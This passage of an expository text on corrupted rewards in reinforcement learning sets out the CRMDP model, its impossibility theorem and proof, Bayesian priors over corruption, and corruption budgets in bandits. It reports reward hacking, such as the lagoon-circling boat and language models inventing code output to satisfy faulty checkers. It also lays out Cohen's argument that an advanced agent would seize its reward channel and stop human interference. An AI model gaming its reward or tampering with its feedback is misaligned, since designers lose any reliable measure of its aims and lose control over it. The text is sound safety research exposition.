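The VRL rule cannot protect the robot from such an accident. Before its first visit to the shower, the robot has no reason to expect a short circuit, so B and Q agree and the rule permits the shower. When the robot steps in, the sensor shows 1. The robot then drops every candidate utility function that does not assign 1 to the shower, so Q(1 | shower) becomes 1. It also learns that the shower produces a reading of 1, so B(1 | shower) becomes 1 as well. Because the false reading has changed both beliefs in the same way, they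 still agree, and the rule continues to permit the shower.

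## The corrupt reward decision process and its impossibility theorem

A VRL agent fails in the shower because a false reading looks exactly like a true one. Another agent might do better, for example by comparing readings across many states or distrusting unusually high ones. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues defined the corrupt reward Markov decision process (CRMDP) to study whether any agent can learn the true reward. A CRMDP is an MDP in which each reward passes through a second function before it reaches the agent.

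A CRMDP has six parts:

μ = ⟨S, A, 𝓡, T, R, C⟩

S and A are finite sets of states and actions, 𝓡 is a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1, and T is the transition function. R gives the true reward of each state. The new part is the corruption function C, which takes a state and its true reward and returns the observed reward:

R̂(s) = C(s, R(s))

Where the reward channel works, C(s, x) = x. In the shower with the short-circuited sensor, C(s, x) = 1 for every x. The agent always knows its state and sees R̂(s), but never sees R(s). An ordinary learning algorithm therefore treats R̂ as its reward function and learns to maximise it.

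The definition attaches rewards to states alone. This loses little, because a state can include the previous state and the last action.

### What counts as corruption

Earlier theory had mostly studied wireheading. In a CRMDP, wireheading is one of several kinds of corruption, because C describes the error in each state, whatever its cause. A software bug that sets the reward to its maximum gives C(s, x) = 1 in the states that trigger the bug. A hijacked reward channel does the same in the states where the agent controls it. The model can also represent errors in interpreting human behaviour. For example, if an agent infers rewards by watching a person, it might always mistake the person's action in one state for a wish to stay there. The inferred reward is then the observed reward, and C makes it too high in that state.

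The best-known real case is the boat-racing agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers trained it on the video game CoastRunners, where players score by hitting targets along the course, and assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, timing its turns to hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

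The scoring program worked as written, but the case still counts as corruption because the true reward R stands for what the designers want, such as a good finishing position. The score roughly tracks this on most of the course, but in the lagoon the score is high and the true reward is close to 0. This broad definition assumes that every state has a true reward, including states the designers never thought about.

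### Corruption and random noise

Many learning algorithms can still work when rewards are wrong at random. Suppose every true reward is 0 or 1 and a sensor randomly flips 20% of its readings in every state. The average reading is then 0.8 in a state worth 1 and 0.2 in a state worth 0, so an agent that visits both often enough can tell which is better.

If the agent knows the error rates, it can also recover the true values. Let e₀ be the chance that a true 0 reads as 1, and e₁ the chance that a true 1 reads as 0. Then

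average reading = e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁) · true reward

The agent can subtract e₀ from each reading and divide by (1 − e₀ − e₁) to get a number whose average is the true reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) constructs corrected rewards of this kind, including for more than two reward levels. The method fails if e₀ + e₁ = 1, because the average reading is then the same in every state.

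In a CRMDP, by contrast, the error in each state is fixed, so it does not average out. It also varies between states, so an agent that looks for high readings may end up seeking states where the reading is wrong.

Language model training shows the same difference. In a common method, a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic problems with deliberately faulty checkers. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final performance. When a checker systematically accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and make up the code's output. By the end of training, 0.6% of its answers were correct, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker, according to *Checking the Checkers*,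 a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026).

A systematic error sometimes only delays training. When Egashira and colleagues' checker wrongly rejected correct answers in one format, the model learned to avoid that format. Random noise can do serious damage, though its effect varies. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cover, a model scored 72% on a mathematics test after researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without flips. Another model collapsed with 30% flipped. Gupta and Joshi consider the lack of a theory of errors that a model can learn to exploit the largest gap in this field, and suggest corrupted-reward theory as a starting point.

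### The theorem and its conditions

The agent does not know which CRMDP it is in. It knows only a class 𝓜 of possible ones. Everitt and colleagues prove an impossibility result for classes that meet three conditions:

1. The possible rewards are a finite set of evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends.
2. Every function from states to these rewards is a possible true reward function.
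3. Every corruption function is possible, in combination with every true reward function.

The class may include many transition functions or only one, which the agent then knows from the start. Write Worst(π) for the worst-case regret of policy π over 𝓜. For every policy π, every starting state and every number of steps t,

Worst(π) ≥ ½ · max{π̌} Worst(π̌)

The maximum on the right is over all policies π̌, including ones designed to do as badly as possible. Even the best policy therefore has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy. The result is called a No Free Lunch theorem, after similar results about optimisation that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.

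### The proof

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image that produces the same observations. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) describes a simple version. A player has two buttons, only one of which pays a point, and a scorekeeper reports each result. After a few rounds the reports reverse. The buttons may have swapped while the scorekeeper is honest, or the buttons may be unchanged and the scorekeeper may have started reporting the opposite of every result. Both explanations predict the same reports in every later round, so the player can't tell which is true by playing on.

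The general construction takes any environment μ, with true reward function R and corruption function C, and defines its mirror image μ⁻ by

R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s)

C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x)

The transition function stays the same. Because the class contains every reward function and every corruption function, it contains μ⁻ as well as μ. The rest of the proof has four steps.

1. The observed rewards are identical, because the new corruption function undoes the flip before applying the old one:

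   C⁻(s, R⁻(s)) = C(s, 1 − (1 − R(s))) = C(s, R(s))

A policy depends only on what the agent observes, so any policy π visits the same states with the same probabilities in both environments.

2. Whichever state the agent is in, its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1. Over t steps,

   G(μ, π) + G(μ⁻, π) = t

   where G is the expected total true reward.

3. Let M be the highest total that any policy can expect in μ, and m the lowest. By step 2, the policy that does worst in μ does best in μ⁻, where it collects t − m. The largest possible regret in μ is M − m. Now choose μ to be the environment in the class where M − m is largest. For this μ, M − m is the largest worst-case regret of any policy.

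4. The worst-case regret of π is at least as large as its regret in μ and its regret in μ⁻, so it is at least their average:

   Worst(π) ≥ ½ · [M − G(μ, π) + (t − m) − G(μ⁻, π)] = ½ · (M − m)

   The last equality uses step 2 to replace the two G terms with t, which cancels.

The even spacing of rewards ensures that 1 − R(s) is always a possible reward, but the result does not require even spacing. For any two policies, the difference in total true reward is a weighted sum of the values R(s). This sum is largest when each R(s) is either 0 or 1, so some environment with the largest possible regret uses only those two rewards, as does its mirror image. The result therefore holds for any finite set of rewards between 0 and 1 that includes both 0 and 1. In the shorter conference version of the paper, Everitt and colleagues add that they chose the range from 0 to 1 for simplicity and that their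 results hold more generally.

### Two states and two rewards

The smallest interesting case has two states, the shower and the kitchen, and two rewards, 0 and 1. The robot can go to either state at each step. There are 4 possible true reward functions and 16 possible corruption functions, which makes 64 environments. Suppose the sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. These readings fit both an environment without corruption, in which the shower is worth 1 and the kitchen 0, and an environment in which the shower is worth 0, the kitchen is worth 1, and the sensor swaps 0 and 1.

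| Policy | True reward per step, honest | True reward per step, mirrored | Worst-case regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always kitchen | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shower with probability 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Toss a fair coin each step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No policy can have a worst-case regret above 1 per step, so the theorem puts the minimum at 1/2. A robot that always makes the same choice has a worst-case regret of 1, and so does one that always follows the higher reading. Choosing by fair coin flip achieves the minimum. A robot that alternates between the two states has the same regret as the coin flip over any even number of steps, so randomness is not essential.

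Hedging can therefore reduce an agent's worst-case regret by at most a factor of two. The robot that tosses a coin ignores its sensor and learns nothing, but no policy that uses the sensor has a lower worst-case regret.

### Whether any agent can beat a random one

Everitt and colleagues summarise the theorem as showing that, without some assumption about the corruption, "no agent can outperform a random agent". Nik Khah similarly writes that no strategy does better than guessing. No strategy has lower worst-case regret than the fair coin in the two-state example, but this does not hold in general for an agent that picks its actions at random.

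Suppose the robot has three actions, two of which lead to the shower and one to the kitchen. If it picks actions at random, it spends two-thirds of its time in the shower, and its worst-case regret is 2/3 per step. A robot that divides its time equally between the two states has a worst-case regret of 1/2 per step. It does better because it knows where its actions lead, although it knows no more about the true rewards.

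With more states, the robot may be unable to achieve a regret as low as 1/2. Suppose it can move freely among k states, and consider k environments that all produce the same readings. In each environment, a different state is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. Whichever state the robot chooses is worth 1 in only one environment, so its true reward averaged over the environments is 1/k per step, and its worst-case regret is at least 1 − 1/k. With ten states this is 0.9, above the theorem's minimum of 0.5. Choosing states uniformly at random achieves this bound, so in this case no agent has a lower worst-case regret than the random agent.

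The summary is also exactly right if the 64 environments in the two-state example are equally likely. Any set of readings is consistent with each of the four true reward functions under exactly four corruption functions. The readings therefore carry no information about the true rewards, and every policy, including a random one, has an expected true reward of 1/2 per step.

### Finite states, visible states and fixed corruption

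The model assumes that the number of states is finite, that the agent always knows which state it is in, and that the corruption function never changes. These assumptions rarely hold outside simple examples, and Everitt and colleagues list what happens without them as open questions. All three make learning easier, so dropping them does not help the agent.

The proof doesn't depend on the number of states. With infinitely many states, M − m may have no maximum over environments, but the same bound follows from choosing environments where it is arbitrarily close to its supremum. If the state is partly hidden, the agent has less information, so the two mirrored environments still look alike. If the corruption function changes over time, its mirror image can reverse its input at every step in the same way.

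A fixed corruption function can also cover a reward channel whose condition changes, because a state can include that condition. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world that stores the agent's reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. Moving one block causes a temporary error, while moving the other spoils every later reading. If the state includes the positions of the blocks, a single fixed function describes both kinds of damage.

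The same team extended the CRMDP to other kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations and answers to the agent's questions. In their simulated world, the agent may see only part of the true state. A learner that tries to check every state would then face a much larger set of states, which it cannot always tell apart. The three assumptions therefore matter far more for proofs that an agent can learn than for this proof that it cannot.

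### Assumptions that separate the mirrored environments

A more serious objection is that the theorem is obvious. Everitt and colleagues call it "not surprising", since allowing every corruption function leaves no connection between observed and true reward. The objection is fair if the theorem is meant to describe the real world, where nobody believes that every corruption function is possible. But the proof needs only one environment with the largest possible regret and its mirror image, so an assumption that leaves both in the class does not lower the bound.

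Assuming that similar states have similar true rewards is not enough on its own, because 1 − R varies exactly as smoothly as R does. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019), the designers supply a distance between states, and the true rewards of two states never differ by more than that distance. Two states conflict if their observed rewards differ by more than it. The paper also assumes that each corrupt state conflicts with the honest states more than any honest state conflicts with all the other states.

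Their algorithm ranks the states by how much they conflict with the rest and marks them as corrupt from the top down until no conflicts remain. The added assumption rules out the mirror image of such an environment, in which nearly every state is corrupt but most readings still agree with their neighbours.

They tested the method on a grid of 25 squares with true rewards from 6 to 10. Two corner squares had a true reward of 6 but gave readings of 11. A standard learner went to one of these corners and collected an average true reward of 48. With the detection algorithm it collected 64, as much as a learner trained on the true rewards, though it needed about 1.8 times as many rounds of training. Their proof that the agent finds an optimal policy also requires that some optimal policy avoids every corrupt state. And the distance has to suit the true rewards, so the designers must already know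 something about the rewards they want the agent to learn.

Background knowledge can play the same role. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a small grid version of the boat race without explaining the goal. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single arrow tile that gave a reward, whereas Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out that the arrows formed a circuit and completed laps. Qwen's average true score was 48, compared with 13 for GPT-5-mini. The comparison shows that a model can get information about the goal from something other than the reward. Because Qwen also earned a higher observed reward, it does not show that chasing the reward caused GPT-5-mini's failure. Qwen's inference would also have misled it if the designers had wanted the boat to stay in one place.

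### The worst case and smaller amounts of corruption

The theorem also concerns only the worst case. It does not show that an agent will probably fail, and a designer may reasonably think a sensor that reverses every reading is very unlikely. This objection limits the theorem's practical implications more than any other. But an agent that searches for high readings will tend to find the states where errors make the readings high, as the boat did in the lagoon, so bad cases are not merely a matter of chance.

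The argument from indistinguishable environments also works when the total corruption is small. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) studies agents that learn from comparisons between options, with a limit ω on the total error in the feedback over K rounds. The first option is better than the second by ω/K in one environment and worse by ω/K in the other, as long as ω/K is at most 1/4. The feedback in both environments is a fair coin toss. Its error is at most ω/K per round, so the total error stays within the limit.

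The agent cannot tell the environments apart, so in one of them it chooses the worse option at least half the time on average and loses at least ω/2 in total. If the limit ω is 10 over 1,000 rounds, the difference per round is 0.01 and the loss is at least 5. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), a working paper, uses a similar pair of environments whose true rewards differ only in the fraction of situations where human feedback is wrong.

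In these comparisons, limiting corruption also limits the damage, because the corruption can hide only small differences in value. Limited corruption can do more damage in a CRMDP, because a single corrupt state can have an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and an agent that stays there loses up to 1 at every step.

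## What a prior over reward corruption can and cannot settle

The impossibility theorem concerns the worst case, whereas a Bayesian agent gives each possible environment a weight and maximises expected true reward. Everitt and colleagues call this the CR agent, short for "corrupt reward". It values observed rewards only as evidence about true ones. If it considers an accurate sensor far more likely than one that reverses every reading, it has a reason to choose one action over another. How well it does depends on its prior and on how far the readings can correct that prior.

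### Odds that no reading can change

An environment μ and its mirror image μ⁻ give every history h the same probability, so the odds between them never move from where the prior put them:

w(μ | h) / w(μ⁻ | h) = [w(μ) · μ(h)] / [w(μ⁻) · μ⁻(h)] = w(μ) / w(μ⁻)

The smallest example has one state. Its true reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the sensor reads 1. The four possible corruption functions make the sensor report the true reward, reverse it, always show 0 or always show 1. Four combinations of corruption function and true reward are consistent with the reading. The table gives their probabilities under a uniform prior over the four functions, and under a prior that puts 90% on an accurate sensor and splits the rest equally among the other three functions.

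| Sensor | True reward | Uniform prior | 90% honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the truth | 1 | 25% | 90% |
| Always shows 1 | 1 | 25% | 3.3% |
| Always shows 1 | 0 | 25% | 3.3% |
| Reverses the truth | 0 | 25% | 3.3% |
| **Chance that the true reward is 1** | | **50%** | **93.3%** |

All four combinations predict with certainty that the next reading will also be 1, so further visits don't change the table. Most of the 93% comes from the 90% that the designers put in.

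Readings from other states can help a little if the prior connects them. Suppose the robot knows that one corruption function applies everywhere, and it reads 1 in the shower and then 0 in the kitchen. That rules out a sensor that always shows 1, and the robot's confidence that the shower is worth 1 rises to 27/28, or about 96%. The only remaining alternative is the sensor that reverses everything, which began with 1/27 of the honest sensor's weight, and that ratio will never change.

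More generally, the true reward function and the corruption function affect the history only through the readings they jointly produce. Once the agent has read every state, it can learn nothing more from its rewards.

Language models also need some default when the evidence cannot settle a question. Nik Khah asked several of them whether the scorekeeper in the two-button game was lying, without giving them any independent check of the results, which leaves the correct answer undefined. Qwen2.5-72B answered "lying" every time after the reports had reversed and 19% of the time when they had not. Llama-3.1-70B gave that answer 83% and 16% of the time, respectively.

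A good prior is still useful. Suppose the observed reward is 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, and the robot applies the 90% prior to each state separately. It goes to the shower, which is a mistake only if the shower is worth 0 and the kitchen is worth 1. The chance of both is 1/15 × 1/15, so the expected regret is about 0.004 per step. The worst-case regret is still 1 per step. More visits do not reduce either number, and the designers cannot use them to check whether 90% was right.

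### A universal prior over corruption

Designers who have no opinion about sensors might take the weights from a universal prior over programs that specify a transition function, a true reward function and a corruption function. AIXI's own prior is unsuitable because it covers only observed rewards. No published paper appears to work out what the broader prior implies for mirrored environments, but the main consequence follows from the theorem's construction.

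A program for μ becomes a program for μ⁻ with a short addition that replaces R(s) by 1 − R(s) and reverses the input to C. Let c be the length of this addition in bits. Making the same change twice restores the original environment, so the shortest programs for μ and μ⁻ differ in length by at most c bits. With weights of 2 to the minus program length,

2^(−c) ≤ w(μ) / w(μ⁻) ≤ 2^c

The constant c depends on the programming language but not on the environment or on how long the agent has been running. The ratio does not change as the agent gains experience.

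A constant factor can be large. If c is 10, the prior could favour an accurate sensor over a reversed one by up to 1,024 to 1. It may well favour the accurate one, because passing on a number usually takes less code than reversing it. But someone could define a universal machine on which the reversed version is shorter, and no sensor reading would correct the resulting prior. Leike and Hutter found this weakness in AIXI.

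A preference for short programs also causes a less obvious problem. Take the transition function as known. Any true reward function and corruption function together determine the readings R̂, so describing R̂ takes at most a few bits more than describing the pair. In the other direction, a few extra bits turn R̂ into any of these complete explanations:

1. Every reading is true.
2. Every reading is reversed.
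3. Every true reward is 0, and the channel produces the readings anyway.

All three are therefore within a constant number of bits of the simplest explanation, whatever the readings are. All policies are equally good under the third, so it does not affect what the agent does. The first two have opposite effects on its choice of policy, and the shorter one has more influence.

In the boat race, the correct explanation is that the real aim is a good finishing position and that the score is misleading in the lagoon. This is probably longer than "the score is right" because it has to describe both the aim and the exception. A CR agent with a universal prior may therefore trust the score and circle in the lagoon, as the reward maximiser did.

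### Occam's razor and irrational people

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives an argument of this form for a related problem, in which an agent watches a person and tries to infer what the person wants. The paper models the person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The agent sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

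An agent that already knows the policy π perfectly, and so needs no more data about it, still cannot identify the reward function R. Every reward function fits π, because some planner produces π from it, such as the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it is given. The planner plays the same role as the corruption function, so the impossibility theorem carries over.

A preference for simple hypotheses usually gets around results of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann show that here it does not. They construct three simple decompositions of π:

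- The person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
- The person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is the negative of that one.
- The person ignores rewards, and the reward is 0 everywhere.

Each of these three decompositions takes only slightly more code than π itself. Every decomposition contains enough information to produce π, so none can be much shorter than these.

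Any sensible decomposition (p, R) also has a twin, (−p, −R), where −p does with a reward function what p would do with its negative. The two minus signs cancel, so

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The twin needs extra code for only two sign changes, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person who pursues R with some mistakes from one who wants the opposite and nearly always fails to get it. If the agent considers only these two possibilities and gives them equal weight, their rewards cancel and every policy has an expected value of 0.

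Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible decomposition is much more complex than the simplest ones. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly the last digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for goods, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and a person may change their answer after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove this conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". They note that such a definition would probably solve the original problem.

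Their proofs also depend on the programming language. In a contrived language, the correct decomposition could be written as the single digit 0. They therefore require a language in which operations such as negation add at most c bits, and leave the choice of a suitably small c to intuition. This seems a mild requirement, since few people would call a language reasonable if a minus sign needed many bits.

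People nevertheless judge each other's preferences all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. Such assumptions play the same role as the 90% in the sensor example.

### Two explanations of where reward comes from

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent's ability to experiment would make things worse.

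Cohen illustrated the argument with a magic box in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, and a program reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as the number on the box (the "distal" explanation) or as the number the camera records (the "proximal" explanation).

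Unlike mirrored environments, these explanations make different predictions. If the agent writes a 1 on a piece of paper and holds it in front of the camera, it receives a reward of 1 whatever the box displays, which refutes the distal explanation. The agent has then correctly learned what determines its observed reward, and it has a reason to control the camera.

The experiment does not test what the designers wanted. The agent may conclude that "what satisfied us was the sending of the reward itself", in the words of the paper's abstract, and no observation can refute this. In CRMDP terms, this is the hypothesis that the reward is never corrupt, so even the reward from the piece of paper is true.

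The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen sets out in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a human does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the costs and benefits of learning.
3. It does not start with a very strong bias against the proximal explanation.
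4. It can test the two explanations against each other cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules something out, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably do it.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent runs the test and adopts the proximal explanation. With the last two, it can also take over the camera and stop people from interfering. Cohen concludes that this would kill everyone, because the agent would use all available resources to make its future rewards slightly more secure.

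The second, third and fourth assumptions trade off against each other. Suppose the agent gives the proximal explanation a probability of p, the test costs 1 unit of reward, and control of the camera would add 0.5 per step for the remaining T steps. Testing is then worthwhile if 0.5 · p · T > 1, or

T > 2 / p

If the proximal explanation takes 10 more bits than the distal one, a universal prior makes p about one in a thousand, and an agent that maximizes reward over more than roughly 2,000 future steps will run the test. An agent that maximizes only its next five rewards will not run it unless p is above 0.4. Cohen accepts that the argument does not apply to such short-sighted agents, but expects many developers to want agents that plan for the long term.

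The third assumption can fail for agents with narrow tasks. For an agent that has only seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than an explanation involving a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records the winner. Cohen expects this advantage to disappear in agents that work in the real world, since they have to model cameras and computers anyway. One interviewer suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent to ignore those rewards. But the agent could then explain reward as whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the cancel button. Cohen thought that enough such complications might make the proximal explanation too complex to consider, and wanted someone to study the idea.

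The best-known objection to the first assumption is Turner's argument that trained systems do not optimise reward. A note added in 2023 to Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target* limits the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without a learned model of the world. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that must play a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, the agent must use the score to work out what counts as success in each game, which Cohen regards as deliberately optimising reward.

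This reply shows that such an agent has to use reward as information, but not that it would prefer forging a score to winning the game, because it could be treating the score as evidence about some other aim. For that further conclusion, Cohen relies on the third assumption, that a generally capable agent would not dismiss the proximal explanation without testing it.

Designers can also break some of the assumptions on purpose. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that does not plan as the second assumption requires, and another that works in a sealed room with its operator, so that nothing it does outside can affect its reward during an episode. Cohen doubts that all developers will take such precautions. Cohen's estimate, deliberately biased towards optimism, is a 10% chance that every dangerously capable agent built without them will happen to violate at least one assumption. That number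 is a personal judgement, and the essay's argument for its conclusion depends on all six assumptions holding.

### Trusted states and a limit on corruption

If neither a prior nor an experiment identifies the true reward, designers can try to rule out some kinds of corruption in advance. Everitt and colleagues study classes of CRMDPs with limited corruption, which means that

1. the designers have a set of safe states, such as the laboratory, where every reading is true;
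2. of the n other states, which they call risky, at most q are corrupt.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" rejects the natural alternative of assuming that readings are never wrong by more than some small ε, because that assumption fails in all of the paper's examples, including the lagoon and the shower.

They also assume an easy environment, in which

1. the agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time, so it never falls into a trap;
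2. it can stay in any state for as long as it likes;
3. for every δ between 0 and 1, at most δ · n of the risky states have a true reward below δ.

The third condition requires, for example, that at least half the risky states be worth 1/2 or more. This excludes environments where only one state has any value and corruption hides it. The condition does not cover safe states, because an agent that could earn high rewards there would have no need to leave. Everitt and colleagues admit that the second condition rarely holds outside toy problems. They include it partly because a failure under easy conditions is a stronger negative result.

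### Why the CR agent can still fail

The theorem compares the CR agent with a reward maximiser, which has the same kind of prior but maximises expected observed reward. Both give every environment in the class some weight. For any n ≥ q > 1, there is a class that meets all the conditions above and in which, as the number of steps t grows,

Worst(reward maximiser) / t → 1 − 1/n

Worst(CR agent) / t → 1 − 1/n

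Worst-case regret is again the largest regret in any environment in the class. With six risky states, both agents can incur a regret of 5/6 per step forever.

For the CR agent, the theorem requires a prior under which, in at least one environment in the class, one state has a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others once the agent has read every state. Nearly all priors satisfy this, since for any non-trivial class the exceptions have measure zero in the space of priors. The exceptions include some highly uniform priors, under which several states may tie.

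The proof is easiest to follow with n = 6. From any state, the agent can go directly to any risky state. The possible rewards are 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1, and every safe state is worth only 1/6. With these rewards, the third condition for an easy environment requires the lowest true reward among the risky states to be at least 1/6, the second lowest at least 2/6, and so on, so at least one state must be worth 1. Corruption affects at most two states. Suppose the agent has tried every state and found these readings:

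| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| True reward, no corruption | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| True reward, states 1 and 6 corrupt | 1 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 |

Both rows of true rewards meet every condition, so both environments belong to the class. If the CR agent's prior makes state 6 look best, the agent stays there in both environments. In the second, it collects 1/6 per step, while the optimal policy for the true rewards would collect 1 per step in state 1. The few steps spent exploring don't affect the long-run average, so the regret approaches 5/6 per step.

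A more suspicious prior does not avoid the problem. If the agent distrusts the highest reading and prefers state 4, the class contains an environment in which state 4 is worth 1/6, state 1 is worth 1 and the other readings are true. If it prefers state 1, it gets 1/6 per step even in the environment where every reading is true. For the reward maximiser, the proof keeps only environments in which exactly one state has a reading of 1, so the maximiser prefers that state under any prior.

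The example also shows why q has to be more than 1. If only state 6 were corrupt, the other five would be worth 1/6 to 5/6, and no state would be worth 1 unless state 6 was. An agent that knew at most one state was corrupt could therefore trust the highest reading here. Two errors remove this guarantee, even when they are a tiny share of all states. With 100 risky states and 2 corrupt ones, 98% of the readings are true, but the worst-case regret is 0.99 per step.

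These figures measure regret in the worst environment in the class, not expected regret under the agent's prior. The CR agent minimises expected regret by definition. Suppose it assigns 1% probability to the environment in which states 1 and 6 are corrupt and 99% to no corruption. Its expected regret from staying in state 6 is 0.01 × 5/6, or about 0.008 per step, and no policy does better under its prior. The theorem shows that the agent will never find out if the 1% case is the real one.

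Despite the theorem, the CR agent can still do better than the reward maximiser in some cases. Suppose the designers know that water damages reward sensors, and they give the robot a prior that assigns a 90% chance to a false reading in the shower. The CR agent will bake cakes instead, while the reward maximiser will choose the shower even if its prior contains the same information. The CR agent does better because it uses the designers' knowledge about the sensor, which it could not have learned from the readings.

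A less ambitious agent can have a lower worst-case regret than either. In the six-state class, the risky states have an average true reward of at least 7/12, so an agent that picks one of them at random at each step loses at most 5/12 per step. Quantilising agents, which choose at random among options that score well enough, build on this idea.

### Budgets for total corruption

Research on bandits has produced much more encouraging results about corruption. A bandit problem has several options, called arms, and no states. Each arm pays random rewards around a fixed average, and the learner has to find the best one. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, add an adversary who can change the rewards. If rₜ(a) is the original reward of arm a in round t and r̂ₜ(a) is the changed one, the total corruption is

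C = Σ{t} max{a} |r̂ₜ(a) − rₜ(a)|

Click fraud is one example of reward corruption. A bot keeps searching for terms that bring up a competitor's advert and never clicks on it, so the advertising platform underrates the advert. Standard bandit algorithms are easy to fool like this because they base most of their decisions on a few early rounds. Over T rounds, an adversary can make such an algorithm permanently discard the best arm by corrupting a number of early rounds proportional to log T.

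Their own algorithm runs several copies of a learner in parallel. The slower copies handle a small random share of the rounds, so they receive a small share of the corruption. If the total corruption C is 100 and a copy handles 1% of the rounds, it receives 1 unit on average. When a slow copy eliminates an arm, the faster copies drop it too. The algorithm's regret grows in proportion to C, apart from logarithmic factors, and it does not need C as an input. They also prove that regret must grow at least linearly with C for any algorithm whose regret is logarithmic when there is no corruption.

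Later work improves on this bound, in which corruption multiplies a term that is large when the arms are hard to tell apart. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) replaces this product with a separate added term of roughly C times the number of arms, according to the summary in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026). For MDPs, *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) reports that the best regret over t episodes is about √t plus the total corruption of rewards and transitions, ignoring terms that do not depend on t.

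*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives a regret bound of about U + √(U · C) plus smaller terms, where U grows only with the square of log T. This can be far below C because this kind of analysis calculates regret from rewards after corruption. Regret in true reward can be higher. In Lykouris and colleagues' model, the two measures can differ by up to 2C, since corruption can raise the learner's total reward by C and lower the best arm's by C. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) proves a lower bound proportional to C for a related class of problems.

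All these guarantees are useful when C grows more slowly than the number of steps. If the short circuit in the shower lasts for 100 steps and the sensor then dries out, C is at most 100 however long the robot runs, and the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. If the sensor stays broken, with a reading of 1 and a true reward of 0, it adds 1 to C at every step. After t steps C equals t, and a bound of √t + C permits a regret larger than t, which is the most any agent can lose. A single permanently corrupt state is therefore enough to make the guarantee useless. If regret is measured in observed rewards, the bound still holds, but a robot that stays in the shower has no regret even though its true reward is 0.

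Some papers count corruption only on the actions that the learner takes. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) does this for bandits, and *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (2026) does it for MDPs. C then depends on the robot's behaviour, because the broken shower adds 1 to C for every step the robot spends in it and nothing while the robot bakes. If the robot explores 100 states equally often and two are corrupt, 2% of its steps are affected. If it then settles in the state with the highest reading and that state is corrupt, every later step is affected. The slower copies in Lykouris and colleagues' algorithm would not help, because a learner that sees only 1% of the shower's readings still sees only false ones.

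## Checking rewards from more than one place

The house robot can measure the shower's reward only while it stands in the shower, where water has short-circuited its sensor. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can likewise observe a state's reward only from that state, so Everitt and colleagues call such states self-observing. If the agent observes a high reward in a corrupt state, it can't check that reading from any other state, however long it explores.

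But a person in the kitchen could tell the robot that standing in the shower is worthless. Everitt and colleagues worked out the conditions under which such reports let an agent learn the true reward.

### Decoupled feedback and observation graphs

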